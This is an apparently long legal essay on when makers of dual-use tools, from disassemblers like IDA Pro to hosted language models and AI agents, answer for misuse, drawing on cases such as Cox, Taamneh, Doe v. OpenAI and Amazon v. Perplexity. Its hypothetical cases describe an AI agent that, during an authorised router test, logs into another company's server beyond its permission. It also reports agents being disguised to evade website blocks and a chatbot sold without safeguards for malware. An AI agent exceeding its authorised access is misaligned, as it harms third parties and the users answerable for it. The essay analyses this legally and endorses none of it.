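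The developers relied on section 1201(f), which protects people who reverse-engineer a program to make another one work with it, a property called interoperability. To qualify, a person must:

1. have lawfully obtained the right to use a copy of the program;
2. be looking for information that was not already readily available;
3. have, as their only purpose, making an independently created program work with others; and
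4. not infringe copyright in the process.

Someone who meets these conditions may also build tools for the job and share them with others for the same purpose. Smith held that bnetd failed the fourth condition, because people freely played unauthorised copies on its servers. That reasoning is open to question, because the condition, as Open Casebook gives it, is about whether the reverse engineer's own acts infringe, and the pirated copies mostly belonged to players. In effect the developers lost a defence because of what their users did, which under T4 should not happen to a toolmaker.

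Corellium, the most recent of these toolmakers, has done better. It sells a simulated iPhone on which researchers look for flaws in iOS, Apple's operating system. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the simulated phone cannot make calls or open the App Store, and Corellium screens customers before letting them use it. Apple sued after talks about acquiring the company fell through. In *Apple Inc. v. Corellium, Inc.* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit agreed with the trial court that copying iOS to build the product was fair use. EFF welcomed the decision as protecting both the creation and the sale of software for security research. In August, the Eleventh Circuit (2023) refused to rehear the case and said the Supreme Court's new ruling on fair use in *Warhol* did not change the result.

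The victory has limits for toolmakers. The fair-use ruling covers only the copying that Corellium did itself. Apple also accused Corellium of contributory infringement, or helping others to infringe, and Tushnet (2023) notes in *Apple v. Corellium out* that the court sent those claims back for further analysis. The court also marked the opinion "do not publish", which in that circuit means later courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

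### The position of a disassembler's maker

None of these cases decided whether a company is liable for selling a disassembler, so the view that Hex-Rays is safe is an inference from them. *Sega* and *Connectix* establish that many people who disassemble programs are acting lawfully. A disassembler therefore has substantial lawful uses, and under *Vault* those uses protect its maker from a claim of contributory copyright infringement, even if the maker knows that some customers are pirates.

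Section 1201 doesn't seem to change this conclusion. Translating ordinary machine code does not decrypt anything or bypass a check. An analyst may well use IDA to find out how a copy-protection system works, but the engineers in several of these cases also used general-purpose tools, and the plaintiffs sued over the resulting product. Hex-Rays would face more legal risk if it sold an add-on that removed the protection from a particular game. A court that followed Reavley would assess the add-on separately, so IDA's legitimate uses would not help much.

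### Applying the cases to language models

The analyst in cases 1 and 2 has the manufacturer's permission, so she has little need of fair use. An independent researcher who bought the router in a shop would rely on *Sega* in case 1, and a court would ask why she wanted the information and whether she could have got it another way. Case 2 looks much the same, because her purpose does not change when a model explains the code to her. Reinhardt drew no distinction between disassembling by hand and by machine. If the researcher had accepted a licence that forbids reverse engineering, she would risk breaching it with either tool.

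Using a chat model adds two complications. Accolade and Connectix kept their copies in-house, while code pasted into a hosted model also goes to the developer's servers. If the developer stored the code or trained a later model on it, it would need its own justification, because *Sega* protects people for what they themselves are trying to learn. The second complication arises if she asks the model to write a replacement for the router's software. The court faulted Atari for copying instructions its program did not need, and a model that has just read the original could easily copy similar details. Accolade avoided this by writing its games from a manual that described only what the console required.

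The developer of a general-purpose model can pass the three tests in section 1201(a)(2) without much difficulty. The model's primary purpose is not circumvention, it has plenty of other uses, and a sensible company will not advertise it for cracking software. But the section also covers services, so a company that offered an agent specifically for removing copy protection could be liable even though the underlying model has many other uses.

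The court decisions about users no longer help in case 3. The courts asked what the user was trying to do and assumed that the copying served that purpose. Accolade's decompiler read three cartridges because engineers had plugged them in. It could not decide that a file on one of Sega's own computers would be more informative. An agent connected to IDA can choose which parts of a program to examine, but the analyst's purpose still explains what it does as long as it stays inside that program. Her purpose of testing a router does not explain a login to another company's server.

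The server's owner would also have a complaint, because fair use excuses copying but not unauthorised entry into a computer. Section 1201 has the same limit. Its security testing exception, subsection (j), requires authorisation from the computer's owner or operator and does not cover conduct that violates the CFAA. The analyst had that authorisation only for the router. *Atari* is the closest case to hers, since it denies fair use to anyone working from an improperly obtained copy. But in *Atari* a lawyer made a false statement to get the code, and no person did anything comparable in case 3.

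The cases against toolmakers do not fill the gap. *Vault* and section 1201 both concern a maker who supplies something that customers then use to copy or to get past a lock, and liability depends on the product's design, uses and marketing. An agent sold for lawful testing could satisfy all of those tests and still enter the wrong server. Case 4 also has no customer. The bnetd developers built and ran their tool, and Smith held them liable for both, under section 1201(a)(2) for supplying the tool and under section 1201(a)(1) for the circumvention itself.

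## When the maker of a dual-use tool answers for its users

The rule that protected Quaid, and that would probably protect Hex-Rays, comes from a Supreme Court case about video recorders. The Court later made an exception for sellers who promote unlawful use, and in March 2026 it extended the protection to a company that kept serving customers after repeated warnings that those customers were breaking the law. T4 is therefore well supported in copyright law. Other areas of law give more weight to what a maker knows about a particular customer and what it can still do about them, and a company that hosts a language model can usually know and do far more than Hex-Rays.

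### Copyright, from video recorders to internet access

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder that customers used to copy television programmes. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, recounts that the justices first voted five to four against Sony, then reheard the case and in 1984 ruled for Sony by the same margin. The majority in *Sony v. Universal* asked whether the product was capable of substantial non-infringing uses, the test that Reavley later applied to RAMKEY. The Betamax had two such uses. One was recording programmes whose copyright owners, including the big sports leagues and the children's presenter Mister Rogers, were happy to have them recorded. The other was recording a programme to watch it later, which was fair use even if the owner objected. The test favours makers because it depends on what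 a product can do, regardless of what most buyers do with it.

Two companies that distributed file-sharing software, Grokster and StreamCast, relied on this test in their defense. Their predecessor, Napster, had kept a central index of its users' music files, and a court held that it had to use the index to block infringing ones. Grokster and StreamCast designed their software without a central index, so they had no control over it once users had installed it. The Supreme Court ruled against them anyway in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It explained that *Sony* only stops a court from inferring a bad purpose from the sale of a product that has lawful uses. If other evidence shows that a distributor set out to promote infringement, the distributor is liable for inducing it. Here, both companies had tried to attract Napster's former users, neither had tried to filter out infringing files, and both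 earned more from advertising as people used the software more. The Court added that the failure to filter would not have been enough by itself.

*Cox v. Sony Music* concerned a company that had no such purpose but knew who was misusing its service. Cox sells internet access. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music unlawfully. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but in two years it terminated only 32 for repeated infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, because it had kept serving subscribers it believed would infringe again in order to keep the revenue from their accounts.

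On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Thomas's majority opinion, joined by six other justices, holds that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its customers to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning it had no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough to make a provider liable. Thomas cited a 1911 case about an unlicensed film of *Ben Hur*, in which the Court had said that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans did not make the seller liable. The film company still lost that case because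 it had advertised the film for the unlawful use.

Ochoa objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a recorder and had nothing more to do with the buyer, so it could not tell which buyers would infringe. Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could cut off a subscriber it learned was infringing. The majority's rule treats the two companies alike, and by the same reasoning it would treat Hex-Rays and the host of a language model alike. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) reads the ruling as covering online services of all kinds.

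Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, excused Cox for a narrower reason. A notice identified an internet connection, so Cox could not tell whether the infringer was the subscriber, someone else in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. That reasoning would be less helpful to a company hosting a model, because the company can often read the request and connect it to one person's account.

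*Cox* also left some kinds of copyright liability alone, including vicarious liability. A company can be vicariously liable for infringement it doesn't know about if it has the right and ability to control the infringement and profits directly from it. Ochoa says most courts treat the power to close an account as sufficient control. A model's host has that power. Profit is harder to prove. The Fourth Circuit had cleared Cox on this point because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and a chatbot subscription looks similar. A host that charges by the token earns more from each additional request, but a court might still want proof that customers chose the service because it let them infringe.

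Trademark law has a different rule. Under the Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Inwood*, a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa points out that this is nearly the standard the Court rejected in *Cox*, and he expects defendants to challenge it. For now, a supplier with the same knowledge could be liable for its customer's counterfeit labels but not for the customer's pirated songs.

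### Helping someone commit another kind of wrong

If a customer uses a model to commit fraud or break into a computer, the victim cannot rely on copyright law and may instead accuse the developer of aiding and abetting. The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh*. A gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul in 2017, and relatives of one of the dead sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, whose platforms ISIS used to recruit. They relied on a federal statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance".

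The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) ruled unanimously for the platforms. It defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and warned that a looser definition could make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods. The less a defendant helped, the stronger the plaintiff's evidence must be that the defendant meant to assist. The Court contrasted the platforms with Linda Hamilton, who had laundered the proceeds of her partner's burglaries so systematically that an earlier court held her liable for a murder he committed during one of them. The platforms had given ISIS no special treatment, according to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), and the claim rested mainly on their failure to act.

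Failing to act can still lead to liability when the law imposes a duty to act. In a passage of the opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, the Court said the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers who were using a service for illicit ends, but that such a duty might exist in some situations. Even then, it said, breaching the duty would not turn the platforms' "distant inaction" into knowing and substantial assistance. In a separate opinion noted in *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies*, Justice Jackson called the decision narrow and warned that its general principles may not carry over to other contexts.

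Twitter carried posts that ISIS had written, whereas a language model may write a fraudulent email itself and tailor it to the intended victim. That is more substantial assistance on the sliding scale, so a court might accept weaker evidence about the developer's state of mind. The court would still need some evidence, and usually nobody at the company knows about the conversation while it is happening.

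Aiding and abetting also requires that someone else commit a wrong. In case 3, the router analyst asked for a lawful test. If she committed no wrong when the agent entered the other company's server, the developer cannot have helped her commit one. In case 4, there is no customer to help. The server's owner would therefore need a direct claim against the developer in case 4, and probably in case 3 as well. The court decisions that protect makers from liability for their customers' wrongs would not block that claim.

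The Court did describe one way a helper can be liable for harm nobody planned. A man who helps others break into a building at night may have to pay for a fire they accidentally start with their torches. Similarly, a developer that deliberately helped a criminal use an agent to break into one company could be liable if the agent foreseeably damaged a second. The developer in case 3, however, had no unlawful purpose.

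*Risley v. Uniswap* extended similar protection to people who write code that runs by itself. Uniswap is a cryptocurrency exchange built from smart contracts, programs that carry out trades automatically when their conditions are met. Unidentified fraudsters used it to sell worthless tokens, and investors who lost money sued the company that wrote the contracts. A&O Shearman's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal Of Federal Securities Law Claims* (2025) reports that they alleged the company knew about the scams and ignored them. The trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, compared this to suing the payment app Venmo over a drug deal. In February 2025 the Second Circuit agreed with her on the federal claims. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) reports that the court described the contracts as "collateral" to the fraud and the founder's promotion of the exchange as "too attenuated" from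 the purchase of any particular scam token. Failla dismissed the remaining claims in March 2026, including one for aiding and abetting fraud, and The Block's *Uniswap wins full dismissal in long-running scam token class action* reports that the investors may not file them again.

The Second Circuit's *Nessa Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* supports T4 in a case where software acted without its author's involvement and the author allegedly knew of the misuse. But it is a summary order and states that it has no precedential effect. The contracts also did exactly what their code specified for both honest and fraudulent tokens, and a human fraudster supplied everything that made a trade a fraud, whereas an agent that decides to log in to a server commits part of the wrong itself.

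### Criminal laws against hacking tools

Many countries make it a crime to supply a hacking tool, whether or not a buyer ever uses it. Most of these laws follow Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime. The article requires member countries to punish anyone who intentionally makes or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as unlawful access, intending someone to use it for such an offence. It expressly exempts tools for authorised testing or protection of computers. The treaty's drafters considered covering only programs with no lawful use, but thought this would make prosecution too difficult. They chose "primarily" as a compromise and expected it to exclude most dual-use tools.

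IDA Pro and general-purpose language models fall outside this definition. The word "adapted" could matter more for models, because a person who downloads an open model and retrains it specifically to break into computers has arguably adapted it for that purpose, even though the original developer did not design it for that.

The British version is broader in one respect, because a supplier's belief can be enough. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to make or supply an article, including any program or electronic data, intending it for use in hacking, and separately to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. Security researchers worried that the second offence would cover them, since anyone who publishes a scanning tool knows that some attackers will download it. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the developer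 made the article solely for crime, whether it is on general sale through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully, and IDA does well on all three.

A supplier's beliefs about one customer can differ from its beliefs about customers in general. Hex-Rays has no reason to think that any particular licence is likely to be used to break into someone's server. If staff at a model company read a user's plans to break into a hospital's network and left the account open, they would find it harder to deny believing that the model was likely to be used for the attack. The company could dispute whether giving access to a hosted model counts as supplying an article, but the attack code the model then wrote would be electronic data.

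Germany's Constitutional Court has narrowly interpreted a law that looked stricter than Britain's. Section 202c of the Criminal Code, which took effect in 2007, punishes people who prepare certain data offences by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. The head of a security company, an academic and a Linux user complained that the section made their ordinary work criminal. In May 2009 the court dismissed their complaints because the section did not apply to them. It covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention that it be used to commit these offences. That intention must be outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or the seller's advertising. A program that is merely suitable for crime is not covered. The security company also used real malware in its tests, but it was not preparing an offence because its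 clients had agreed to them.

The United States has no equivalent general offence of supplying hacking software, so prosecutors have to treat the seller as a helper. They did this with Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer who wrote NanoCore, a remote access tool for operating one computer from another. Technical support staff use such tools every day, but NanoCore could also record keystrokes, collect passwords and secretly switch on a webcam. Huddleston sold it for $25 on Hack Forums, a website where many users were openly looking for ways to spy on people. He said he had intended it for people who could not afford professional software. He had posted warnings against misuse, and he used his licensing system to disable the copies of some customers he caught hacking.

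In July 2017 Huddleston pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, and the following February a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison. Because of his plea, no court had to rule on whether NanoCore's lawful uses protected him. By pleading guilty, he admitted that he had meant to further his customers' crimes, which is the point on which most cases against toolmakers fail. The prosecution's evidence of that intent was largely about where he had sold the program and what he knew about the buyers. His power to disable copies was awkward for the defence, because each time he cut off a customer, he created evidence that he knew how customers were using NanoCore.

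### How IDA Pro and a hosted model compare

Four facts about a toolmaker recur in these cases: what it designed the tool to do, how it marketed the tool, what it knew about the particular user, and whether it could still control how the tool was used. The table compares a copy of IDA running on the customer's machine with a general-purpose model running on its developer's servers on each of these points.

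| Factor | Legal weight | IDA Pro | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design purpose | Can make the maker liable if the tool has no substantial lawful use | Low risk: analysts use it for defence, repair and research | Low risk: lawful uses are far more numerous than unlawful ones |
| Marketing | Can make the maker liable even if the tool has lawful uses | Low risk: Hex-Rays sells to professionals | Low risk, unless the company advertises help with crime |
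| Knowledge of a particular user | Rarely enough alone in copyright or aiding and abetting; more important in trademark and negligence | Low risk: Hex-Rays knows who bought a licence but not which files they open | High risk: the company may hold the conversations, automatic warnings about them, and complaints from victims |
| Continuing control | Needed for vicarious liability in copyright; strengthens a claim that the maker should have acted | Low risk: Hex-Rays can refuse to sell another licence | High risk: the company can refuse a request or close the account at once |

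The first two factors put IDA and language models in general in the same position, which is why the comparison seems so natural. But the same factors can distinguish one model from another. In 2023 a seller on Hack Forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual safeguards, for writing malware and fraudulent emails. That seller would be in much the same position as Huddleston.

The other two factors depend more on how the model is hosted than on the technology. A developer whose customers run an open model themselves is in a position close to that of Hex-Rays. A developer that hosts a model under zero data retention is somewhere in between, because it could close a customer's account but may have little evidence of misuse.

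### Doe v. OpenAI

A California case may decide how much a company's knowledge and control matter when it has both. A plaintiff using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI on 9 April 2026 over a former boyfriend's conduct. Her lead claim is negligent entrustment, which courts developed for cases such as lending a car to an obviously drunk driver. The lender is liable for their own carelessness in handing over the keys, so the victim need not prove that the lender wanted a crash. Her claim therefore avoids the main obstacle in *Taamneh* and *Cox*, where the plaintiffs failed because they could not prove the required intent.

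According to *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by Doe's lawyers at Edelson PC, months of conversation with ChatGPT led the man to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. He also used ChatGPT to write dozens of reports that presented Doe as mentally disturbed, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. In late August 2025, OpenAI's automatic safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company closed it. OpenAI rejected his appeal the same day, saying it had carefully reviewed the account, but restored his access a day later with an apology. He sent the company a series of agitated emails, one with a link to a report that scored Doe's behaviour and gave her full name.

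In November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself, identified the man as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing further. His messages became threats, and he used ChatGPT to put one into a simple code before sending it to her and her relatives. Police arrested him in January 2026. A criminal court found him unfit to stand trial, but in April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

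If these allegations are true, OpenAI knew more than the general fact that some customers misbehave. It also had more control than someone who lends a car, who cannot take back the keys mid-journey. And it restored the account, which makes the case harder to describe as mere inaction. Hex-Rays could hardly suspend or restore access to an offline copy of IDA.

Doe still has several things to prove. Courts developed negligent entrustment for physical objects such as cars and guns, and OpenAI can argue that a conversation service is not something one entrusts to anyone. She also has to show that keeping the account closed would have made a difference, since a determined stalker can write his own letters or use another chatbot. Her lawyers had not seen the man's conversations when they filed the case. The complaint emphasizes a chat entitled "Fetal suffocation calculation", but the law professor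 Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), thinks the title probably referred to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women harms their babies. The weapons flag could have been a similar misunderstanding, in which case restoring the account would look more reasonable.

In the latest reported ruling, on 13 April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said that it was first informed of the situation on 8 April and suspended the account that day, but the first claim is hard to reconcile with Doe's November report. The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

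Other plaintiffs have less evidence of this kind. In a federal suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone. The first argument will be harder to make against Doe, who told OpenAI what was happening. In February 2026, before Doe sued, the San Francisco Superior Court combined twelve other ChatGPT cases into a single proceeding, but most of those are about harm to the users themselves.

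### Whether monitoring should count against a company

One objection to Doe's claim is that it could discourage a useful precaution. OpenAI knew about the man partly because it had built a system to look for dangerous users. If that knowledge makes it liable, a company that never looks will be safer in court than one that does. Peter Henderson's Stanford HAI article describes a related problem with Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The more a developer shapes its model's answers to make them safe, the harder it is to argue that they are somebody else's content, so the law may reward developers who do less to make their models safe.

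Companies afraid of liability may also remove too much. In *Taamneh*, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates free-speech cases, argued that broad liability would lead platforms to take down lawful speech. It said a platform should be liable only if it knew that a specific post substantially assisted a terrorist act. Volokh has similar doubts about Judge Kahn's order. OpenAI may choose to close an account, but a court that orders it to do so restricts the speech of a user who was not at the hearing. Volokh asks whether a court could also cut someone off from Gmail.

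Ignorance offers less protection than the objection assumes. Negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew, so a jury could decide that a company with hundreds of millions of users was careless not to look for dangerous ones. Where the law requires actual knowledge, courts often accept wilful blindness in its place. The Supreme Court defined this in a 2011 patent case as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A company that switched off its warnings because it feared what they would reveal could meet that definition, but one that stored no data because its customers wanted privacy probably would not.

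This does not remove the incentive entirely. A plaintiff with a warning from the company's own files is in a much better position than one who must first persuade a court that the company should have been looking. In copyright law, the DMCA partly solves this problem for websites that host other people's files. These sites do not have to search for infringement, but to keep their protection they must act quickly once they know of a specific infringing file. Sotomayor complained that *Cox* makes those rules nearly pointless, because a company that is not liable for ignoring notices has little need for the protection it would get by acting on them.

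A similar rule for models would make an automatic flag a reason to investigate, and would protect a company that investigated honestly but reached the wrong conclusion. It would impose liability when the company had specific, credible information about a dangerous user and kept serving them without a reasonable explanation. OpenAI could defend its August decision under this rule if the chat logs show that the flag was a mistake. It would have more trouble defending its conduct in November, because the information then came from the victim, and the company would have received her email even if it had never monitored anyone.

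## Who performs the act: user, vendor or software

In the cases about dual-use tools, nobody doubted that customers had committed the wrong. Cox's subscribers shared the music and Huddleston's buyers spied on people, so the dispute was about how much the seller had helped. A company that sells an AI agent cannot assume that a court will treat the customer as the one who acted. If a court finds that the company itself entered somebody's computer, T4 is irrelevant, because the company has to answer for its own act.

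Under T3, acts performed with a tool belong to whoever operates it. IDA Pro's operator is obviously the analyst, who picks the file, gives the commands and reads the screen. With an agent, the user states a goal, a model on the developer's servers picks the steps, and software on some machine carries them out. The first federal appeals court decision on who performs the resulting act under hacking law came in a case about shopping.

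### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Comet is a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. It works much like Google Chrome, except that the user can switch on an AI agent called the Assistant, which carries out tasks on websites. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026) divides the system into three parts. The browser and the Assistant both run on the user's computer, while Perplexity's AI systems run on the company's servers. If a user wants to buy a kettle, the data takes this route:

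1. The user logs in to Amazon through the browser. Amazon sends back a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the user on later visits, and the browser stores it.
2. The user asks the Assistant to find a kettle. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it, with the user's instructions, to Perplexity's servers.
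4. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send an instruction back to the Assistant.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser sends the next request to Amazon.

A coding agent runs the same loop, with a command line instead of a browser. Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's, and the user's password stays on their device. A screenshot can still show Perplexity whatever is on the page, which may include past purchases.

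Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not welcome in the store, and repeated this afterwards in a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity carried on, and chose not to use a user-agent string, a line of text that would have shown Amazon when a customer had switched the Assistant on. Amazon blocked the Assistant for a time, and accuses Perplexity of then disguising it. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

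Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and the CDAFA, California's computer-crime statute. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the whole case. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that she found an agent's continued access may be unlawful once the website forbids it, even if the account holder has agreed. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused it on the day it was due to begin.

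Riley (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that when the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a decades-old statute. The court lifted the injunction on 4 August.

### How the Ninth Circuit reached its answer

Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the three-judge panel deals only with the word "accessed".

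The panel first asked whether Perplexity's own computers communicated with Amazon's, and found that they did not. It then asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to gain access. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers played an active part by steering the Assistant around a customer's account, and pointed out that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. Perplexity preferred a comparison with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. The panel did not choose between these comparisons (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

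The panel relied instead on the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" means a person, and the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That rules out the Assistant, but either the shopper or Perplexity could still be the "whoever", because the definition the panel cited, which comes from the federal firearms laws, includes corporations.

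The panel chose between them using *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 case about a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate in return for money. In that case, the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The panel concluded that the user entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entry.

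The panel supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so the rule helped Perplexity even though it was not being prosecuted. The panel also worried that if Perplexity's access was illegal, a shopper who asked for it might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting, and it doubted that Congress had intended this.

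The ruling makes the user the person who accessed Amazon. Eric Goldman, writing on Technology & Marketing Law Blog, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users, and the opinion does not rule this out. A shopper with a valid account has a good answer to such a claim, since Amazon let her in. According to Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use agents in breach of its rules, but nothing in the record suggests that it has closed any over the Assistant.

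Amazon's claim under the CDAFA failed for the same reason as the federal one, although the California statute is worded more broadly. The statute covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, and defines access to include causing input to a computer. A server that sends the Assistant instructions on which button to press arguably causes input to Amazon's computers. The panel accepted that the definition may be wider, but held that the inquiry still concerns "the person accessing or causing the access", and that this was the user. This is the weakest step in the opinion, because two people can cause the same event.

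Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the panel found Amazon's evidence of such harm weak. For instance, if the Assistant made shopping worse, the users who had chosen it would probably blame the Assistant.

### What the ruling leaves open

The panel wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It ruled only on access under the CFAA, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence so far. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the area of civil law that includes negligence and trespass. In a footnote, it preserved Amazon's right to restrict its customers through terms of service. The panel also declined to say whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers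 itself.

ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the panel did not rule on authorisation, which Chesney had decided in Amazon's favour. The appeal was against a preliminary injunction, so the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on access. The trial court could still reach a different conclusion on fuller evidence.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal (FindLaw, 2026). It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the ruling should not "occupy the field" where there is so little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues in the trial court.

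### Earlier disputes about who did it

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that gathered a person's social-network accounts in one place. In December 2008 it offered $100 to users who brought in 100 friends, and with the users' permission it sent invitations through Facebook. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power switched to others. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. It compared Power to a man carrying a shotgun, whom a bank may turn away even if a friend has lent him the key to a safe deposit box there.

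Power's users and Comet's users both wanted software to do something for them inside their own accounts. The Perplexity panel distinguished the cases in two ways. The earlier court had assumed, without discussing it, that Power itself had accessed Facebook. And according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. Permission matters only if the defendant accessed the computer, so a cease-and-desist letter was decisive against Power but made no difference to Perplexity.

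The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision in which a trial court held that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it collected data Facebook had already sent to the user. The Assistant also clicks and navigates, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) treats one similarity as decisive: in both cases, the defendant's servers had no direct connection to the plaintiff's.

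Copyright courts have had to decide whether the user or the vendor makes a copy. In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that recorded and stored programmes on the company's own servers. Customers used a remote control at home to choose what to record. Film studios and television networks sued, claiming that Cablevision was copying their programmes. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that the customers made the copies. The court distinguished between asking a copy-shop employee to copy a book, which the employee then chooses to do, and pressing the button on a machine, which "automatically obeys commands".

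The Second Circuit asked whose decision produced each copy. Cablevision would have lost if the court had asked whose machine did the work. An AI agent doesn't fit well as either the machine or the employee in the copy-shop comparison. It has no legal personality and starts only when somebody starts it, as a machine does, but it has to work out what the customer wants and how to get it, as an employee does. A Comet user who names a particular kettle is close to pressing a button, but one who asks for "something nice for my mother" leaves most of the choice to the software.

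In 2014 the Supreme Court limited how far a company can avoid responsibility by arguing that the customer pressed the button. Aereo rented out thousands of tiny antennas so that customers could watch broadcast television online, and argued that the customers transmitted the programmes. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*, the Court held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, largely because its service resembled the cable systems that Congress had meant to cover.

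*Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) is closer to Amazon's complaint. RMG sold software that let ticket brokers get past the puzzles meant to keep automated buyers off Ticketmaster's website. A federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Ticketmaster would probably win on copyright, circumvention and breach of contract. The court declined to rely on the CFAA because Ticketmaster had not quantified its loss. Goldman still finds the facts unclear, but understands that the brokers ran the software while RMG relayed their requests through different internet addresses to avoid being blocked. He wonders whether Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers if the Perplexity ruling is right, or whether Amazon should win against Perplexity on other grounds. The two results are compatible if relaying the requests made RMG a participant, or if the dispute over access does not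 affect the other claims.

### A spyware company and its government customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that lets a government read the messages on a phone and listen through its microphone. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it only supplied the technology, and that its government customers operated Pegasus and collected the information.

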